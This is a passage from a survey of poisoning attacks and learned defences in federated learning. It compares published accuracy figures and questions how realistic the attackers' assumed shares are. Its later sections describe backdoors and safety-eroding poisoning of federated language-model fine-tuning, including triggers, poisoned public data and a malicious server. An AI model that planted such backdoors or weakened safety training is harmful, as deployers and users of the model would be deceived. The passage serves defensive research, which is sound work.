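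1. The server reconstructs 16 images from each client's update, using 30 steps of gradient inversion.
2. A pre-trained network converts the images into lists of features.
3. The server compares three sets of features: the client's current ones, its earlier ones, and the average over all clients in the round. It measures the distance d between two sets by maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how much two samples differ, and converts it into a similarity, 2cos(tanh(d/2)) − 1. Identical sets score 1.
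4. A policy trained with TD3 chooses five numbers: weights for the three similarities and for the quality of the reconstruction, and a cut-off.
5. The server computes a weighted score for each client, excludes clients whose score is too far below the highest, and averages the rest according to their scores.

Suppose the policy gives a weight of 0.1 to reconstruction quality, 0.4 to the similarity between current and earlier data, 0.3 to the similarity between current and average data, and 0.2 to the similarity between earlier and average data. An honest client with values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.85. A malicious client with values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.43. If the cut-off is 60 per cent of the highest score, or 0.51, the server excludes the malicious client. The server also counts each client's exclusions and gives less weight to clients that have been excluded often,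 even when they pass.

The next table gives its final accuracy under the learned attack, in per cent, beside the best of the earlier results for other defences.

| Dataset | Best of five other defences | AdaAggRL |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar data | 73.0 (FLTrust) | 96.6 |
| MNIST, different data | 49.0 (norm clipping) | 95.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.0 (clipped median) | 83.4 |
| EMNIST | 24.0 (FLTrust) | 87.9 |
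| CIFAR-10 | 64.5 (FLTrust) | 75.3 |

On each dataset, AdaAggRL's accuracy varied by no more than 1.3 points across the learned attack, LMP, IPM and explicit boosting. It also withstood LMP and explicit boosting on MNIST when up to 90 per cent of clients were malicious. That result cannot hold for every attack, because a malicious majority that behaved consistently would determine the average that the server compares each client with.

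Wang and colleagues did not test AdaAggRL against a backdoor with a trigger. A backdoor client that trains normally on the same poisoned images every round might look as stable as an honest one. They acknowledge that an attacker could try to craft harmful updates while keeping the reconstructed data stable, and leave such attacks to future work.

### Switching between rules

*FedStrategist* is a much simpler learned defence. Haque, Kamal and Hossain (2025), in *FedStrategist*, have the server choose between plain averaging, the median and Krum in each round. It bases the choice on three measurements of the updates: how much their lengths vary, how far their directions agree, and the length of their average. The reward is

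change in accuracy − λ · cost of the rule,

where the server measures accuracy on a small validation set, and the costs are 0.1 for averaging, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum.

The learning algorithm, LinUCB, predicts each rule's reward as a weighted sum of the three measurements, adds a bonus for rules it has rarely tried in similar conditions, and picks the rule with the highest total. Like POLAR's method for choosing layers, LinUCB is a bandit method, so it optimises the current round without planning for later ones.

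Haque and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them malicious. In the loud attack, malicious clients multiply their updates by about five. In the stealth attack, their updates match the average length of honest updates. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

| Attack and clients' data | Averaging | Median | Krum | FedStrategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, very different | 20.2 | 27.4 | 10.0 | 28.7 |
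| Stealth, moderately different | 39.4 | 33.3 | 21.4 | 38.8 |
| Loud, similar | 43.3 | 44.4 | 40.0 | 44.3 |

The learned choice was about as good as the best single rule each time, which would help a server that does not know in advance which rule that is. But Haque and colleagues claim more than their numbers support. They call Krum the clear winner when clients' data are similar, although it came last. They also say that adjusting λ moves the server from risky averaging to safer rules, but by their own count the server used averaging in 92 per cent of rounds at λ = 0.1 and in 94 per cent at 0.5, 1 and 2.

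This follows from the reward, in which a higher λ penalises resource-intensive rules more heavily. These are the robust rules, so a higher λ should push the server towards averaging. At λ = 0.5, the median's penalty is 0.15 larger than averaging's, so if accuracy is a fraction, the median would have to raise accuracy by 15 percentage points more than averaging in a single round to be worth choosing.

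The attacks may also have been weak. Haque and colleagues describe the loud attack as an enlarged version of the client's honest update. If the stealth attack keeps the same direction but restores a normal length, it is nearly the same as the honest update, which would explain why undefended averaging did best. Haque and colleagues argue that the averaged model was compromised despite its higher accuracy, but they report no evidence about the model other than its accuracy.

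Rule-switching does not account for which clients have behaved badly before. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) addresses this by treating each client's trustworthiness as a hidden quantity that the server must infer. The server then chooses which updates to filter out or reweight, using a network that predicts the long-run reward of each available action.

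### Data, computation and privacy

Meta-SG needs good root data. On MNIST under IPM, accuracy fell from 89.5 per cent with 100 root images to 85.5 with 60 and 69.0 with 20, when two of the ten digits were missing. With 100 images but a strong bias towards one class, it fell to 75.7. Li and colleagues point out that a server could use public data or data from volunteers, and that companies such as Google and Mozilla already have testers who accept weaker privacy. AdaAggRL needs no root data to judge real updates, but training its policy still requires a simulated federated system with its own data.

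Meta-SG and AdaAggRL add computation at different times. Meta-SG simulates at least 200,000 rounds for MNIST and 500,000 for CIFAR-10 before real training starts. If each round took 0.05 seconds, as it did for the learned attack on small greyscale images, the MNIST rounds would take about three hours, not counting the policy updates. AdaAggRL adds work to every real round. With ten clients, a round took 1.7 seconds on MNIST and 7.2 on CIFAR-10, 21 and 50 per cent longer than the average for the five other defences. The server has to run gradient inversion separately for each client, so the extra work grows with the number of clients it selects.

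The loss of privacy is harder to accept, because federated learning exists to keep clients' data away from the server. In the main text of *Meta Stackelberg Game*, the server's root images are a random sample of the clients' data. According to the appendix, the server obtains 200 images by gradient inversion during the first 20 rounds. During adaptation it reconstructs 32 more per round, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps. Li and colleagues blur the reconstructed images to protect the clients, but only after the server has produced the sharper versions.

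Wang and colleagues argue that 16 images and 30 steps are too few to recover recognisable detail. An honest server has little reason to run more steps, since accuracy under LMP on MNIST rose only from 95.5 per cent with ten steps to 96.6 per cent with fifty. But the method does not prevent a curious server from running more, because the server holds every client's individual update. *Mixed Nash for Robust Federated Learning*, which proposes another defence based on simulation, accepts what it calls a minor trade-off of privacy.

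Secure aggregation would stop the server from reconstructing any one client's data, but it would also disable these defences, because meta-SG's trimmed mean, AdaAggRL's scores and *FedStrategist*'s measurements all require individual updates. If Valadi and colleagues are right that gradient inversion rarely works on models configured for performance, clients' data is at less risk, but AdaAggRL and meta-SG's adaptation may lose much of the information they use.

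### Whether the attackers were retrained

A learned defence should be tested against an attacker who has trained against it, since learned attacks owe much of their strength to knowing the server's method. Wang and colleagues did this only for a provisional defence. They trained an attack against ordinary defences, trained the provisional defence against that attack, and then trained the attack further against the provisional defence. Finally, they trained the final defence, AdaAggRL, against the improved attack and measured its accuracy. The defender therefore moved last, whereas in a Stackelberg game the attacker does. Nobody retrained the attack against the finished AdaAggRL, so its high accuracy may partly reflect training on the same attack used in the test.

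Li and colleagues trained their learned attackers only against meta-SG's starting policy, before the first real round. That policy changes during adaptation, and in their ablation it performed badly without adaptation, so the attackers trained against a weaker defence than the one they later faced. Haque and colleagues used two fixed attacks and no attacker that learns, although an attacker could easily influence the three measurements that determine the server's choice.

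A stricter test would keep the whole defence fixed, including its procedure for adapting, and place it in the attacker's simulator. The attacker would then train against it for as long as the defender had trained, and could learn whether to imitate stable data, manipulate the server's measurements or wait until adaptation ends.

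## How closely the experiments match deployed systems

In most experiments with learned attacks, the attacker controls between 5 and 20 of 100 clients. Khan and colleagues describe 20 per cent as a common benchmark and use it to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google Research, concluded that nobody could realistically control such a share of the phones in a deployed system, and that defences with little overhead are enough against untargeted attacks.

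### Which attackers are plausible

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify untargeted attackers by whether they rewrite updates or only alter data, whether they can read the current global model, and whether they act once or throughout training. This gives eight combinations. Two are impossible, because anyone who can rewrite a device's updates can also read the model it receives. They dismiss four more as impractical. An attacker who has broken into a device has no reason to settle for altering its data or for acting only once, and an attacker who can't read the model can't keep adapting the data to it. Two types of attacker remain:

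- A data poisoner corrupts some clients' training data once, before training starts, and never sees the model.
- A model poisoner breaks into devices, reads every model they receive and rewrites their updates throughout training. The learned attacks all need this kind of access.

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a data poisoner could compromise at most 0.1 per cent of clients in a large system of phones, and a model poisoner at most 0.01 per cent. They base these estimates on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on observed attacks. A model poisoner would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a large undetected botnet, or build a new one. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Someone with that much access could earn more by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider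 at the app's developer might compromise far more phones, but would probably control the server as well.

### Accuracy at realistic shares

The next table gives the accuracy Shejwalkar and colleagues report under plain averaging, in per cent.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
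| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

For FEMNIST, the paper's results section gives a loss of about 2 points under model poisoning, not 10. The CIFAR-10 simulation had 1,000 clients. Since 0.01 per cent of 1,000 is a tenth of a client, the simulation can't have contained a fixed malicious group of that size.

Plain averaging's survival is also surprising, because the model poisoner multiplied its updates by factors as large as 10²⁰, enough to destroy the model the first time the server selected a malicious client. On FEMNIST the server made 25,000 selections, 50 clients in each of 500 rounds. With 0.01 per cent of clients malicious, an average of 2.5 of these selections would be malicious, and only about 8 per cent of training runs would have none. Plain averaging probably survived because the score is the best accuracy reached in any round.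 If the first malicious client appears in round 300, the score reflects the 299 rounds before it. The result is therefore better evidence about a server that tests its models and keeps the best one than about averaging itself.

The evidence for robust rules is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at these shares reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Clipping also takes much less computation than Multi-Krum. In a round with 5,000 clients, Multi-Krum has to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates, while clipping only measures the length of each update. For data poisoning, Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest the even simpler defence of limiting how much data each client may contribute.

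Clipping works so well here because it limits how far malicious updates can move the model. Suppose 100 of a system's million devices are malicious, and the server samples 1,000 devices per round for 1,000 rounds. It will receive about 100 malicious updates in total. If the server clips each update to length τ and averages the updates in each round, each malicious update can move the model by at most τ/1,000, and all 100 by at most τ/10. An attacker who plans ahead can choose better directions for these updates but is still bound by this limit. If 20 per cent of devices were malicious, the limit would be about 200τ.

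### A million phones and ten hospitals

The same percentage means very different things in different systems. The costs below are for phones alone, at $25 each.

| Malicious share | In a system of a million phones | Cost of the phones | In a group of ten hospitals or banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | $2,500 | Less than one |
| 5% | 50,000 | $1.25 million | Half of one |
| 8% | 80,000 | $2 million | Less than one |
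| 20% | 200,000 | $5 million | Two |

The learned attack on accuracy needed 8 malicious clients in 100. In a system of a million phones, that share would be 80,000 phones, but one dishonest hospital in a group of ten is already 10 per cent of the clients and can act in every round. Limiting the attacker to 0.01 per cent of clients makes no sense for such a group, where the question is whether anyone could corrupt even one member.

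Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely when the members are organisations such as hospitals and banks. They argue that these members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software, and that an intruder would have to stay in the system throughout training. They say the intruders behind large data breaches steal information quickly and don't alter the infrastructure. This is a reasonable argument about motives and access, but they did not test model poisoning in this setting. Their experiments with 50 organisations covered only poisoned data from customers or patients, which had almost no effect. Their conclusion about phones rests on simulated attacks as well as on cost, but their conclusion about hospitals and banks rests on trust in the members' security, so a robust aggregation rule is still worth having.

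The limit of 0.01 per cent is also doubtful for smaller systems of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply it to systems with anywhere from a thousand to ten billion clients, but the same budget gives an attacker a larger share of a smaller system. An attacker with $125,000 could buy 5,000 phones, which is 0.0005 per cent of a system with a billion devices, 0.5 per cent of one with a million, and half of one with 10,000.

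Small simulations also exaggerate how often at least half of the clients drawn in a round are malicious. Li and colleagues' learned attack did much of its damage to the clipped median after such rounds, which occurred regularly because the simulation drew only ten clients at a time. If a server draws 1,000 clients from a large system in which an attacker controls 20 per cent, or 200,000 phones, the number of malicious clients drawn will nearly always be between 160 and 240 and will practically never reach 500.

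### Fake clients

All these costs apply only if the attacker needs real devices. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) replied that an attacker can simulate many phones on one computer with free Android emulators. Their fake clients have no training data and send λ(w′ − w), where w is the global model and w′ is a random, useless one.

In tests with 1,000 genuine clients, ten fake ones were enough to reduce the accuracy of plain averaging to that of random guessing. With 100 fake clients, accuracy on the Purchase dataset fell by 32 percentage points under the trimmed mean. On Fashion-MNIST, a server combining clipping with the trimmed mean could reach at most 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent without an attack. Drawing only 1 per cent of clients per round made little difference, because the average share of fake clients per round stayed the same.

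Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded this case by assuming that the service already blocks fake accounts. They cite Facebook's removal of 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, and argue that a company facing millions of them should fix its account checks before it uses federated learning. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether those checks work than about poisoning. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) say that an attacker cannot flood well-protected systems such as Gboard and Siri with fake accounts, but that apps built on third-party code may be vulnerable.

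Mozaffari and colleagues also studied a mixed attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to many fake clients. In their example, each botnet device costs $1, but only one in a hundred has the target app and real data, so a compromised client costs $100. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with median aggregation, about 1,000 clients before the fake ones join, and a malicious share of 20 per cent.

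| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8 |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3 |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5 |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6 |

One compromised client was almost as useful as 200, even though it held no images for three of the ten classes. At the same prices, an attack on a million genuine phones would need 250,000 fake clients and cost about $250,000. A well-funded attacker could afford that, but the attack would also depend on the service not noticing 250,000 new devices. Xie and colleagues point out that PoisonedFL's fake phones could also run on a laptop.

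### Rare attacks and the worst case

Cao and Gong also object to judging security by what usually happens. A single malicious client can ruin an averaged model if the server selects it near the end of training. On FEMNIST with 0.01 per cent of clients malicious, the chance that the server selects a malicious client in the last ten rounds is about 5 per cent, far too high for a security guarantee. The operator would probably notice the collapse before release and restore an earlier model, so the attack would waste time but not harm users.

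A less conspicuous attack might do lasting damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this by letting 0.1 per cent of clients, ten times their own limit, poison a model for 5,000 rounds. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, but accuracy fell by almost 5 points under norm clipping, the defence that needs the least computation. However, the attackers optimised each round separately, so the test doesn't show what an attack planned across rounds could do. A test of PoisonedFL with 0.1 per cent of clients malicious would be more informative.

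The study also did not test backdoors, which may need far fewer malicious updates, so its conclusions don't extend to them. Neurotoxin's backdoor, for example, persisted after the attack ended, even when malicious clients had sent only a tiny share of all updates.

Testing a defence against an attacker who controls 20 per cent of clients is still useful because it provides a margin of safety when the attacker's resources are unknown. However, the loss of accuracy in such a test does not predict the loss in a deployed system such as a phone keyboard.

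### Tests under more realistic conditions

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues retested six backdoor attacks under stricter conditions. Between 1 and 10 of the 100 clients were malicious, the server drew ten clients at random each round, and attackers could not magnify their updates. Devices differed in speed, and some lost their connection before sending an update. The server used plain averaging without any defence.

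Random selection alone rules out some published attacks. If the server selects ten of 100 clients each round, an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four malicious clients among the ten in 99 per cent of rounds. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also give a 0.001 per cent chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds, which applies to one particular client. With ten malicious clients, the server selects at least one of them in five consecutive rounds about 13 per cent of the time.

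Several of the attacks had worked almost perfectly on many datasets under idealised conditions, but under the stricter conditions the results depended heavily on the data. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, the edge-case attack still worked well, but DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin had much lower backdoor accuracy. On Purchase, DBA succeeded at one particular share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed at that same share. Several attacks remained strong on images and text. Increasing the share of malicious clients did not always make an attack more effective.

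These conditions still favour the attacker by Shejwalkar and colleagues' standards, since even 1 per cent is a hundred times their limit for model poisoning. The published results also don't cover untargeted attacks, so they don't settle the dispute over those attacks.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also surveyed nine industry federated-learning platforms and found that only two, from IBM and Alibaba, offer robust rules such as Krum. Plain averaging therefore seems a good guess for an attacker, but seven of the nine platforms support differential privacy, which usually involves clipping updates. An attacker who prepared for plain averaging could face norm clipping instead, and the learned backdoor attack failed because of this same wrong assumption.

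### Language models

Organisations can also fine-tune a language model together without sharing their text. They usually train only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in this setting on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Ten clients, up to four of them malicious, took part in all 20 rounds, so the experiment resembles a group of companies more than a network of phones.

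In one test, attackers tried to make LLaMA2-7B give negative answers whenever a trigger appeared. Under plain averaging, they succeeded 44 to 92 per cent of the time across five ways of constructing the backdoor. FLAME did no better (49 to 88 per cent), and neither did FreqFed (53 to 94 per cent), which also filters out unusual updates. Chen, Xu and colleagues' own defence, FedGraph, reduced the rate to zero. It looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously similar, because malicious clients share a goal while honest ones have different data. Attackers might evade it by varying their updates, as PoisonedFL's fake clients did against a similar check.

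When the attack aimed to make the same model comply with harmful requests, the model complied about as often without the trigger as with it, because the attack had weakened its safety training in general. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes an attack with the same aim, in which malicious clients train on unsafe examples that they generate automatically. In its experiments, which covered only Llama2, the server could largely repair the damage by fine-tuning the finished model on safe examples.

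An attacker may not need to control any clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) considers honest clients who unknowingly train on poisoned public data. When 10 per cent of the training data was poisoned, and the poisoned data was spread over all ten clients, the backdoor worked at least 92 per cent of the time on two 7-billion-parameter models. With only 2 per cent poisoned, it still worked more than 70 per cent of the time. The defences Krum and FreqFed kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but failed beyond that.

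Breaking into half of all clients is very expensive, but an attacker can reach them all through a popular dataset, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that adding poisoned examples to such data costs no more than $100. This weakens the argument from cost. However, this attack is data poisoning, so the attacker cannot choose each update or react to the server.

In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server plants a backdoor in a federated language model, whereas the attacker is usually a client. No aggregation rule can protect clients from this attack, because the server is the one applying the rule.

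### Learned attacks and real incidents

No one appears to have published a test of an attack planned by reinforcement learning against a federated language model. Li and colleagues tested their attack mainly on image classifiers, and Yu and colleagues tested POLAR only on images. Zheng and Chen attacked federated reinforcement learning, but used a fixed rule to choose when to act. The tests by Chen, Zhao and colleagues and the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues don't include a learned attack.

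With language models, simulation time is a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. In Chen, Xu and colleagues' example, LoRA trains about 17 million parameters of LLaMA2-7B, not many more than the 11 million of ResNet18. But if a simulated round with a language model took one minute, the 80,000 rounds that Li and colleagues used against Krum would take 56 days.

None of these studies documents a poisoning attack on a deployed federated system. That is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack could easily go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85 per cent without the attack.
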